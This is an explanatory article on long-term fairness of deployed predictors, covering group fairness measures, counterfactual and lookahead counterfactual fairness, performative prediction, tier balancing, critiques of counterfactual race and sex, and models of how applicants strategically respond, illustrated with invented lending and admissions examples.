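# Long-term fairness when people respond to a deployed predictor: do group disparities shrink or grow?

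## Background: predictors that change the people they score

A predictor is a model whose scores inform decisions about people. Lenders use predictors to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort applications, and universities to choose students. These decisions affect the people scored, and some also change their behaviour because of the scoring, so the current predictor partly shapes next year's applicants. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether such systems treat social groups equitably, mostly assumed a fixed population when they defined fairness. Research on long-term fairness drops that assumption and studies whether disparities between groups shrink or grow as people respond.

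In this invented example, a lender approves anyone with a credit score of 620 or more, and its applicants belong to two groups, 0 and 1. Dana, in group 1, has a short credit history and scores 630. The lender approves a small loan, Dana makes every payment, and two years later her score is 675, enough for a larger loan at a lower rate. If she had lost her job and defaulted, her score might have been 560, and the lender would have refused her second application. Another applicant, who scores 610, would have repaid just as reliably but gets no loan, and therefore has no payments on record.

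A round is one cycle of deployment, decision and response, after which the lender scores people again. The response is the change that the predictor or its decisions cause in a person's features or true outcome. For Dana, it was a better credit record. Across many applicants, these changes can widen or narrow the group gap, which is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes.

### Four group measures on one table

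Standard fairness measures apply within a single round. Suppose 100 people apply from each group and, for now, that we know which of them would repay if approved.

| | Group 0: would repay | Group 0: would default | Group 1: would repay | Group 1: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 45 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Refused | 15 | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The lender approves 55% of group 0 and 45% of group 1, so it fails demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to this measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving equal percentages of both groups, even if it chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Second, it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. In this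 example, a perfect predictor would approve 60 people in one group and 40 in the other.

Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who are actually qualified. Of those who would repay, the lender approves 45 of 60 in group 0 and 30 of 40 in group 1. Both rates are 75%, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. The lender approves 10 of 40 in group 0 and 15 of 60 in group 1, which is 25% of each, so it satisfies equalized odds too.

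Equal predictive values, also listed in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022), instead compares outcomes among applicants who received the same decision. Among approved applicants, 82% of group 0 repay, against 67% of group 1. Among refused applicants, 67% of group 0 would have defaulted, against 82% of group 1. The groups differ in both cases, so the criterion is not met. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of definitions, links the choice of measure to whose position one takes. An applicant who would repay cares about the chance of approval, while a lender knows only the score and wants it to mean the same thing in each group.

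No adjustment of the cut-off would rescue all the measures at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that ties them together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that would repay. PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, FNR is the share of good payers whom the lender refuses, and FPR is the share of defaulters whom it approves. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot also have the same FPR and FNR unless prediction is perfect. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The tool had similar predictive values for both groups, but black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts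 to be labeled high-risk.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a weaker pairing, equal opportunity with equal PPV, is possible when base rates differ, but false positive rates must then be unequal. In the lending table, suppose the lender still approves 75% of group 1's good payers but raises that group's PPV to 82%. The identity then gives an FPR of 11% for group 1, compared with 25% for group 0. The lender would approve about 7 of group 1's 60 defaulters, instead of the current 15.

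All these measures depend only on the joint counts of group, decision and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, and showed that they cannot distinguish populations that have the same counts but different histories. Group 1's lower repayment rate might come from employers who refuse to hire its members, or from something nobody would call unfair, and the counts would be the same. Distinguishing these cases requires a model of how the counts arose.

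### Structural causal models and the counterfactual twin

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which calculates that variable from its causes and unobserved factors. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (*Counterfactual Fairness*, 2017) built one for law-school admissions from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American schools. In one version, race, sex and an unobserved factor K, labelled knowledge, all affect a student's earlier grades (GPA), entrance-exam score (LSAT) and first-year average in law school (FYA).

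Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, work through a simplified form with a single group attribute A and no random noise. With invented numbers, and FYA on a standardised scale, it might read:

- GPA = 3.0 + 0.4K − 0.2A
- LSAT = 36 + 5K − 3A
- FYA = 0.1 + 0.5K − 0.3A

A student in group 1 has a GPA of 3.2 and an LSAT score of 38. Calculating what her first-year average would have been had she belonged to group 0 takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction.

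1. Infer the unobserved factors from the evidence. Since 3.2 = 3.0 + 0.4K − 0.2, K must be 1, and the LSAT score agrees.
2. Change the group: replace A = 1 by A = 0 and leave K alone.
3. Recompute everything downstream. GPA becomes 3.4, LSAT 41 and FYA 0.6.

The third equation gives her an FYA of 0.3 in her actual group. The hypothetical student with an FYA of 0.6 is her counterfactual twin, the same person with the same initial unobserved factors but a different group membership. The counterfactual gap is the difference between their FYAs, 0.3.

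Skipping the first step and looking for a real student in group 0 who also has a GPA of 3.2 would answer a different question. By the first equation, such a student has K = 0.5 and so an FYA of 0.35, which would suggest a gap of only 0.05. Kusner and colleagues stress that matching on observed features compares two different people, because a student who faced a handicap and one who did not needed different amounts of K to reach the same grades.

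Their fairness criterion applies the twin comparison to the prediction. Write Ŷ for the prediction, X for the observed features other than group, and Ŷ(A←a′) for the prediction after the three steps have set the group to a′. A predictor satisfies counterfactual fairness (CF) if, for every person with features x in group a, every prediction y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

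The prediction has the same distribution for a person and for that person's counterfactual twin. The definition compares distributions because real models contain noise, so the evidence usually only narrows K to a range of likely values. The condition also applies to each person individually. This is stricter than requiring it on average, since a predictor that strongly favoured half of a group and strongly penalised the other half could still show no average effect.

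A predictor can violate CF even if the group attribute is not among its inputs. A school that predicts from GPA alone gives the student and her twin different predictions because their GPAs differ (3.2 and 3.4). Predicting from K would give them the same prediction, but the school has to know the group to recover K from GPA. Kusner and colleagues proved that any predictor satisfies CF if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect, directly or indirectly. Their predictor built on K was less accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for one that used every feature, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

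Counterfactual fairness (CF) constrains the prediction but not the outcome. Both versions of the student get the same prediction, yet one would average 0.3 and the other 0.6. Zuo and colleagues therefore proposed lookahead counterfactual fairness (LCF), which compares the two versions' outcomes after the student responds to the prediction.

*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that CF is too strong because it forbids every influence of group membership on a prediction, including morally permissible ones. A variant called path-specific fairness forbids only the influences that travel through unacceptable causal routes. For example, a university might accept an effect of race that comes through applicants' preparation but reject one that comes through their access to test coaching. People can still disagree about which routes are acceptable, and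 no dataset can settle that question.

Another difficulty is defining what it means to change someone's race or sex. Kusner and colleagues treat the change as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, some of which are impossible to make together. Experiments can make some of these changes, for instance by altering the name on a job application to change how an employer perceives the applicant's race.

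The most practical problem is that the equations are largely untestable. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even experimental data. Two analysts could agree on every observed number and still give Dana different twins, so any counterfactual gap depends on which model the analyst chose.

### Changing the group or changing the decision

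The lending table included whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no lender can know. This is also a counterfactual, but it changes the lending decision. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) divide causal definitions of fairness into those that consider a different decision and those that consider a different group membership.

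The vocabulary for altered decisions is that of potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Write Y(1) for the outcome with the loan, Y(0) for the outcome without it, and D for the decision, with D = 1 for approval. The lender then observes

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0)

and never sees both for one person. Mishler and Dalmasso give an invented case in which Y records whether an applicant becomes a homeowner. Without a loan, a low-income applicant has a 30% chance. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which brings the chance to about 81%. Both figures describe the same applicant in the same group.

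Group fairness measures can also be written in this notation. Counterfactual equalized odds holds when D is independent of group among people with the same Y(1). This is the condition tested in the table, whose columns sort applicants by whether they would repay if approved. A lender that checked the measure only on loans it had made would see only the top row.

The word "counterfactual" can be confusing because it has two uses. Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness involves changing a person's group, while the "counterfactual" fairness criteria that Mishler and Dalmasso recommend are based on potential outcomes, which involve changing the decision. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) explain that group membership is the treatment and the decision is the outcome in the first case, while in the second the decision is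 the treatment and a later event, such as repayment, is the outcome.

The two also require different evidence. A lender could approve some borderline applicants at random and observe the outcomes. Failing that, it can estimate potential outcomes from past records, provided the records hold every variable that influenced both the decision and the outcome (an assumption the lender cannot confirm from the records). Nobody can assign applicants to groups at random, so the twin has to come from a structural causal model. Coston and colleagues gave this as one reason few risk-assessment tools use CF, because analysts must either specify the whole model or give up important features such as a person's prior history.

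Both kinds of change matter when there is more than one round. Dana's twin may start with a different credit record because the twin belongs to a different group, and how each record then changes depends on the lender's decision.

### Performative prediction

The definitions so far describe a population at one moment, but in performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it is later applied to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2023) to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast alters the economy it describes. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

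The machine-learning version dates from 2020. It describes a model by its parameters θ and introduces a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. (This D is a different object from the loan decision above.) The risk of a model on some data is its expected loss, or average error. Two notions of a good model follow:

- A model θs is performatively stable if no other model has lower risk on the data that θs itself brings about: θs minimises Risk(θ, D(θs)) over θ.
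- A model θo is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when each candidate faces the data that it would bring about: θo minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges more interest where it predicts more default, and thereby causes more default. Suppose the bank predicts the same repayment rate θ for everybody, and the actual rate is then 0.4 + 0.5θ. If it starts by predicting 50%, then 65% repay. It retrains and predicts 65%, and 72.5% repay. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 80%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal. The model that predicts 80% is the stable model, and its mean squared error is 0.16.

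The optimal model in this example predicts 100%. Only 90% of borrowers then repay, so the prediction is too high on average, but the mean squared error falls to 0.10 because borrowers have become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving accuracy "steering", as opposed to "learning". The optimal model minimizes the loss, but it doesn't necessarily benefit borrowers. If the response were 0.1 + 0.5θ instead, the stable prediction would be 20%, but the optimal one would be zero, which would lower actual repayment to 10%.

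Retraining does not always converge to a single stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a sufficient condition for it to do so, which is that the data shift little when the model's parameters change. How little depends on how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the data. The bank can easily check stability by collecting data under its current model, fitting a new one, and seeing whether the new one does any better on those data. Optimality is much harder to confirm, because data gathered under one model do not in general show how people would have responded to another. If retraining leaves the model unchanged, the bank learns only that the model fits the borrowers it helped to shape. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges what one already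 believes.

In the basic framework, the population reacts to each model as though it were the first ever deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. This assumption fits drivers who reroute around a traffic forecast better than it fits borrowers. Dana's second application depends on what the lender decided about her first, and her credit record still reflects that decision even if the lender has since replaced its model. Later versions of the framework add a state that represents this history, so the data depend on the population's past as well as on the current model.

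## Choosing which gap to follow

A lender that wants to know whether its predictor narrows or widens disparities must first decide which disparity to measure. There are four main candidates:

- a gap in decisions, such as a difference in approval rates
- a group gap in later outcomes, such as a difference in average credit scores two years after the decisions
- a counterfactual gap in later outcomes, which compares each person with their counterfactual twin after both have responded
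- a gap in a hidden status, such as socio-economic position, which no database records directly but which shapes both credit scores and repayment

### How the gaps can disagree

In this invented case, everyone would have a later outcome of 5 as a member of group 0. Half the people live near a credit union that group 1 runs for its members, so belonging to group 1 would raise their outcome to 6. The other half live where employers avoid hiring members of group 1, so belonging to it would lower their outcome to 4. If both groups contain the same mix of people, both average 5 and the group gap is zero, so a lender that tracked only the averages would see no disparity. But each person's outcome would differ by 1 if they belonged to the other group, so every counterfactual gap is 1.

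A group gap can also exist without any counterfactual gap. Suppose the outcome depends only on savings, which group membership does not affect. The lender advertises to group 0 on the radio but reaches group 1 mainly through a debt-advice charity, so its applicants from group 1 have less saved on average. Their outcomes average 50, against 60 for group 0. Changing an applicant's group would not change their savings or their outcome, so the gap of 10 comes entirely from who applied.

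Equal decisions can also produce unequal outcomes. Zuo and colleagues describe an applicant who would repay a loan and whose twin would default. A counterfactually fair predictor gives both the same chance of approval, but if both get the loan, the twin ends up with a worse credit score.

### Lookahead counterfactual fairness and its variants

Zuo and colleagues define a response as a function. It takes a person's current unobserved factors, observed variables and prediction Ŷ, and returns new values of the factors and variables. Write Y for the outcome before the response and Y′ for the outcome after it. A predictor satisfies lookahead counterfactual fairness (LCF) if, for all features x, outcomes y and groups a and a′,

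P(Y′(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y′(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

This is the formula for counterfactual fairness (CF) with the later outcome in place of the prediction. The two conditions can conflict. In one of Zuo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is U1 + U2 + A, where U1 and U2 are unobserved factors and A is either −1 or 1. The predictor U1 + U2 ignores the group, so it satisfies CF. People respond by raising each factor by 1, which raises everyone's outcome by 2, so the gap between a person and their twin stays at 2.

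Zuo and colleagues state a general theorem that any predictor satisfying CF violates LCF if the response depends only on the unobserved factors and the prediction, and the twins' outcomes differ to begin with. Twins share the same unobserved factors and, under CF, receive the same prediction, so they respond identically. The equations that produced different outcomes for them before the response still do so afterwards, assuming group membership still affects the outcome at the new values. If credit scores cannot exceed 850 and the response lifts everyone to that ceiling, the gap closes even under a CF predictor.

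LCF is demanding, and Zuo and colleagues warn that imposing it may make a predictor much less accurate. Their weaker condition, relaxed LCF, requires only that the gap shrink:

P( |Y′(A←a) − Y′(A←a′)| < |Y(A←a) − Y(A←a′)| given X = x, A = a ) = 1

The law student from the background section would have a first-year average of 0.3, and the student's twin would have 0.6. If their later averages are 0.7 and 0.8, the gap has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, which satisfies relaxed LCF but not LCF. Later averages of 0.1 and 0.2 would also satisfy relaxed LCF, even though both versions of the student would have lower averages than in first year. Neither condition constrains the level of outcomes, so a school that adopts one of them should track the level separately. Someone who starts with no gap can never satisfy relaxed LCF, because a gap cannot fall below zero.

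The two conditions also treat uncertainty differently. LCF compares distributions, while relaxed LCF compares two outcomes of the same person. Suppose half the people with certain features would get 5 in group 0 and 6 in group 1, and the other half would get the reverse. Given only those features, a person has an even chance of 5 or 6 in either group, so LCF holds even though every counterfactual gap is 1. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter form of CF, requiring the two predictions to be equal with probability 1, but preferred to compare distributions. A lender that cares about individual gaps should therefore also report their average absolute size, as Zuo and colleagues do in their experiments.

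Path-dependent LCF applies path-specific fairness to later outcomes. The user chooses a set of unfair paths from group to outcome. Write X_c for the features that lie on none of these paths and x_c for their observed values. The condition is

P(Y′(A←a, X_c←x_c) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y′(A←a′, X_c←x_c) = y | X = x, A = a)

Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers Dana's credit score by 30 points, 20 because local employers pay the group less and 10 because its members more often choose seasonal work. If the lender judges only the 20 points due to lower pay unfair, it compares Dana with a hypothetical Dana who is paid better but does the same seasonal work. The lender has to close the 20-point gap between them and may leave the other 10 points.

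### Tier balancing

Credit scores and incomes are imperfect signs of how well off someone is, so Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tier Balancing*, follow a hidden variable, the tier, which in lending stands for socio-economic status. In their model, the tier influences both a person's recorded features and whether they would repay. They point out that a real improvement in status can show up as higher income, whereas changing only the recorded income does not improve the person's ability to repay.

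Write H for the tier and A for the group, with a subscript for the round. Starting in round T, the lender makes K successive rounds of decisions. These satisfy K-step tier balancing if

H_(T+K) is statistically independent of A_(T+K)

With K = 0, the groups are balanced before the lender makes any decisions. Independence requires each tier to be equally common in both groups, which is stricter than requiring equal averages. Each decision and repayment outcome changes a person's tier, and Tang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single round of decisions cannot in general balance the groups.

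The lender has to infer tiers from repayment records, which exist only for people it approved. Tang and colleagues assume that a person's chance of repaying equals their tier. Approved and refused applicants at the same tier would therefore repay at the same rate, so the lender can learn about tiers from the records. If repayment also depended on something else, such as the size of the loan, inferring tiers would require a different model.

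Tier balancing compares groups, but Tang and colleagues measure progress towards it by the average absolute gap in tier between people and their twins. They treat tier being independent of group as equivalent to group having no effect on anyone's tier, which is not true in general. For example, half the people might have a tier of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, and the other half the reverse. Tier would then be independent of group, so a lender would have achieved tier balancing, but the average gap would still be 0.1.

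### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

A lender would not need a causal model if counterfactual measures always agreed with group measures. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that CF is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, a group measure.

One half of their argument is that CF implies demographic parity if the unobserved factors are independent of group membership. A CF predictor gives a person the same distribution of predictions whichever group the model assigns them, so averaging over the people in each group gives equal distributions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of university admissions without confounding, meaning without a hidden common cause of group and outcome. When this implication holds, a predictor that fails demographic parity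 also fails CF. The independence assumption is false in the advertising example, because savings differ between the two groups of applicants. A predictor that uses only savings satisfies CF there but approves fewer people from group 1.

In the other half, Rosenblatt and Witter argue from demographic parity to CF. They take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the unobserved factor. A new predictor that returns this factor satisfies CF, since changing the group does not change the factor. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that calling a number "the unobserved factor" does not make it a cause of anything.

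Silva, who co-wrote the original CF paper, supports this with a counterexample, which we can apply to credit scores. A person's score X is μ0 + σ0Z0 in group 0 and μ1 + σ1Z1 in group 1. Z0 and Z1 are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and group membership A is independent of both. The predictor is a person's standing within their own group, (X − μ_A)/σ_A. It has the same distribution in each group, so demographic parity holds. If Dana's standing is 1.5, her twin's standing has mean 1.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ². CF holds if ρ = 1, because the twin's standing is then also exactly 1.5. CF fails if ρ = 0.5, because the twin's standing then averages 0.75 and varies widely around that.

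No dataset can determine ρ, because each person has a score in only one group. The same problem affects later outcomes, so even if two groups had identical distributions of credit scores after every round, the counterfactual gaps could be zero or large.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity need not imply CF once the causal model is fixed, but in their setting the analyst is free to build one. They reasonably warn that an analyst can easily certify a predictor as fair by choosing a convenient model, but this does not make the two measures equivalent. They also found that two simple methods, which rescale scores within each group, beat three existing CF algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. These methods keep people in the same order within their group, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider important for trust. Silva objects that the experiments do not distinguish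 CF itself from CF applied with a wrong causal model.

### Objections to changing race or sex in a model

Every counterfactual gap depends on the assumption that we can change a person's group in a model without changing the model's other equations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that this makes no sense for sex or race. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism that we can alter without affecting the others.

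They use religion to illustrate the problem. When a thrown rock breaks a window, the throw and the breakage are separate events, but Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. If all Catholics abandoned Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, a modular model would still treat "Catholic" as the same cause with the same remaining effects.

Their main example is admission to graduate school at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Rates within departments were roughly equal, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. Causal models usually treat the choice of department as an effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex. Sex would mean something different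 in a world where women and men applied to mathematics equally often, so it is unclear what we could learn from that world about discrimination in ours.

They add that rejecting applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational but not discrimination in the morally serious sense, since no social pattern surrounds earlobes. A model that isolates sex from its social pattern therefore removes what makes sex discrimination wrong. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a group as an alternative, but give no method for calculating a gap from one. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* makes clear that the objection does not depend on whether anyone can change race in practice.

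In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask what an analyst changes when a model switches someone's race. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to switch. Constructivists hold that history and political power created race, and that the concept is worth keeping to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that an analyst can vary race separately from that purpose. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated.

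They also argue that there is no neutral way to choose what to hold fixed. For example, the claim "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" could be true in one model and false in another. They list ten questions for analysts to answer first, including whom they consulted about what race is, and what they lose by coding race as a variable.

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes a related difficulty in correcting for the effects of a person's race. The parents' race is correlated with the same features one generation back, and extending the correction to each earlier generation makes it harder to separate race from the history that produced it.

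Some defenders, including Kusner and colleagues, appeal to perceived race, but Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that we cannot say what people perceive until we have said what race is. Silva argues that the complexity of race does not rule out some aspect of it being a cause. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, proposes changing signals of race instead of race itself, and argues that this is compatible with constructivism. Deciding what counts as a signal still takes sociological and moral judgment.

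Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, find these proposals inadequate and use two levels of description instead. For example, if a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Changing the colour from red to blue always means changing one particular shade to another. Similarly, they treat race as a summary of lower-level attributes and social relations, which they specify in an explicit mapping. Changing race then means changing some of these constituents, so we should expect a lack of modularity between race and its constituents. However, the mapping often allows several versions of the change, and choosing among them remains a normative decision.

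Another option is to keep a person's group fixed. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) ask what different starting conditions would have given that person a different result. In their example, an employer hires anyone who is qualified or in the majority group, so only minority applicants need to be qualified. This method compares people's opportunities and the effort they need, and it does not assume modularity. It cannot replace LCF because it does not measure how far a person's outcome is from their counterfactual twin's.

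Some critics accept a compromise. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* accepts that researchers can test for discrimination if they state and defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. Mossé and colleagues ask for something similar. A lender that reports a counterfactual gap by race should therefore list what it changes along with race and what it holds fixed.

### Restricting the counterfactual to chosen paths

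Path-dependent measures offer a narrower defence. Kusner and colleagues apply one to Berkeley admissions. If we regard the choice of department as the applicant's own, differences that arise through that choice are acceptable. We then keep each applicant's department fixed, change only their sex, and see whether the admission decision changes. Demographic parity measures the full difference of nine percentage points, most or all of which may come from the choice of department. Silva notes that path-specific versions of CF have no simple link to demographic parity, so Rosenblatt and Witter's argument does not apply to them.

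The restriction addresses the complaint that CF forbids too much, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Splitting an effect into paths relies even more on modularity, and they would dispute that choice of department can be separated from sex. The defence works best when the unfair path runs through something an experimenter can vary. Mossé and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned names to otherwise comparable résumés, in which those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. This result doesn't require a complete twin, but interpreting it as an effect of race still requires some account of how names relate to race.

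### What each choice commits the lender to

A lender that follows only the gap in decisions limits its responsibility to what it directly controls. Silva illustrates the drawback with a business owner whose community is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A CF prediction can remove the effect of that prejudice from the score, but customers may still stay away and the loan may still fail, leaving the owner with the debt. Silva suggests that others could share this risk, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

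Following later outcomes reveals such failures, but it also means judging the lender partly by how other people behave. Kusner and colleagues discuss banks that lend fairly to women while customers continue to avoid businesses owned by women. They hope fair lending would still increase the number of successful businesses and gradually weaken the prejudice, but they offer no data. Measuring later outcomes also requires following up the people the lender refused, since a gap measured only among borrowers depends on whom the lender approved.

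Measuring a counterfactual gap requires a structural causal model, a model of how people respond to the predictor, and a defensible account of what changing someone's group means. A lender that lacks these can more honestly report a group gap, as long as nobody takes a gap of zero as proof that group membership makes no difference to anyone.

| Question | What to follow | What it requires | What it can miss |
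|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lender approve both groups at equal rates? | Gap in decisions | Decisions and group membership; for equal opportunity, also who would repay | Everything that happens after the decision |
| Are the groups' average outcomes converging? | Group gap in later outcomes | Follow-up of approved and refused applicants | Opposite effects that cancel out; gaps caused by who applied |
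| Does group membership still affect a person's outcome after the response? | LCF, with the average absolute counterfactual gap | A causal model, a response model and an account of changing the group | Falling outcomes for both twins |
| Is each person's counterfactual gap shrinking? | Relaxed LCF | The same as LCF | How much of the gap remains; falling outcomes for both twins |
| Do only the unfair effects of group membership need to disappear? | Path-dependent LCF | The same as LCF, plus a moral judgment about each path | Unfairness on a path that the user accepted |
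| Are the groups becoming equal in underlying status? | Tier balancing | A model linking hidden status to features, repayment and decisions | Individual gaps that cancel out; errors in the inferred status |

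## Modelling how people respond

A lender has to choose a response model to test for lookahead counterfactual fairness (LCF) or to forecast a group gap. The available models differ in what they assume people know and in whether they assume a response makes anyone more likely to repay.

### Gaming and improvement

*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) describes a bank whose algorithm favours applicants with several credit cards. People may take out extra cards, which raises their scores without making them more creditworthy. This is gaming, which changes features but not the true outcome, whereas improvement changes both.

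Suppose Dana has savings of S thousand dollars and borrows M thousand from a relative on the day the lender checks her account. The lender sees X = S + M, but Dana's chance of repaying is 0.5 + 0.05S. Saving $2,000 more raises X by 2 and her chance of repaying by ten percentage points. Borrowing $2,000 also raises X by 2 but doesn't change her chance of repaying. The lender can't tell from X which she did. If everyone in group 1 borrowed and nobody in group 0 did, the gap in recorded savings could close while the gap in repayment stayed the same.

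Many real actions mix gaming with improvement. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) use preparation courses for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, as an example of gaming, but acknowledge that the courses also teach some of the material. Early research on strategic classification, the study of predictors whose subjects adapt to them, treated every response as gaming. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field distinguishes gaming from improvement.

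The distinction also affects what a lender should tell applicants it refuses. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) points out that advice on how to qualify next time helps applicants but also reveals how the system decides, especially when they share what they learn. Some applicants will use that information to game the system.

### Following the gradient of the score

Zuo and colleagues assume that people change whatever raises their prediction. The gradient of a prediction, written ∇Ŷ, lists how fast it rises with each factor. If U stands for a person's unobserved factors and η for the size of the step, the response is

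U′ = U + η∇Ŷ

With η = 1 and Ŷ = 0.6U1 + 0.3U2, the gradient is (0.6, 0.3). A person with factors (1, 2) moves to (1.6, 2.3), and the prediction rises from 1.2 to 1.65. These factors also cause the outcome in Zuo and colleagues' causal model, so the response is improvement.

With a linear score, everyone takes the same step, including people already certain of approval, whereas with a curved score the step depends on where a person starts. If the prediction is a probability p on a logistic (S-shaped) curve, borderline applicants move most because the slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 90%.

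This model suits cases where every extra point benefits the person, as when a credit score determines their interest rate. It suits a fixed cut-off less well, because people in the model have no reason to stop raising their score once they have passed it.

### Weighing benefit against cost

The standard model in strategic classification is the best response. In the version that Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) use in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, a person with features x chooses the new features x′ that maximise

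f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and c is the cost of changing from x to x′. Suppose the cut-off is 620 and c is 0.04 per extra point, so applicants will raise their score by at most 25 points to get a loan. For an applicant at 600, c is 0.8, so they raise their score to 620. For an applicant at 590, c would be 1.2, so they do nothing. Applicants already above 620 also do nothing. Afterwards there is a cluster of applicants at exactly 620 and nobody just below it. This model fits cases where people know the cut-off and can reach it by their own efforts.

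When several features count, the form of the cost determines which of them people change. If each point costs the same however many a person adds, they put all their effort into the feature that gives the most score for the cost. If costs rise with the square of the change, they spread the effort. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, derive the split for an applicant who can afford to reach the cut-off:

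change in feature i = shortfall × (θi/ci) / Σj(θj²/cj)

The shortfall is how far the applicant's score falls below the cut-off, θi is the weight of feature i, and ci is its cost coefficient. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, equal costs and a shortfall of 5.8, the applicant raises the first feature by 7 and the second by 3. If the cost per point were constant, they would raise the first by 8.3 and leave the second unchanged.

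Efthymiou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a continuous score with no cut-off. In the simplest case, with one feature of weight w, a person who makes effort e gains w·e and loses ½ae². The best choice is e = w/a, which is also a gradient step of size η = 1/a. We can therefore read the step size in the gradient model as a measure of how easily a person can change.

### Investing in qualification and imitating others

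These models assume that people know exactly what a change will require and achieve, but a student preparing for an exam doesn't know either in advance. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) therefore models unqualified people as imitating qualified ones without knowing what score they will get. They can imitate by studying or by cheating, for instance by hiring someone to sit the exam.

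Write G1 for the share of qualified people who pass the cut-off, G0 for the share of unqualified people who would pass without doing anything, and GI for the share who pass after trying to improve and failing. The institution catches a cheat with probability ε and rejects them, and an attempt to improve succeeds with probability q. The expected gains, after costs CM and CI, are

- cheating: (1 − ε)G1 − G0 − CM
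- improving: qG1 + (1 − q)GI − G0 − CI

Suppose G1 = 0.9, G0 = 0.2 and GI = 0.4, an attempt to improve succeeds half the time, and the institution catches 30% of cheats. If cheating costs 0.10 and studying costs 0.25, the student gains 0.33 by cheating and 0.20 by studying, and so cheats. If the institution caught half of all cheats, the student would gain only 0.15 by cheating and would study instead.

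Successful improvement raises the share of qualified people, α. If a share s of unqualified people try to improve, the new share is

α′ = α + (1 − α)sq

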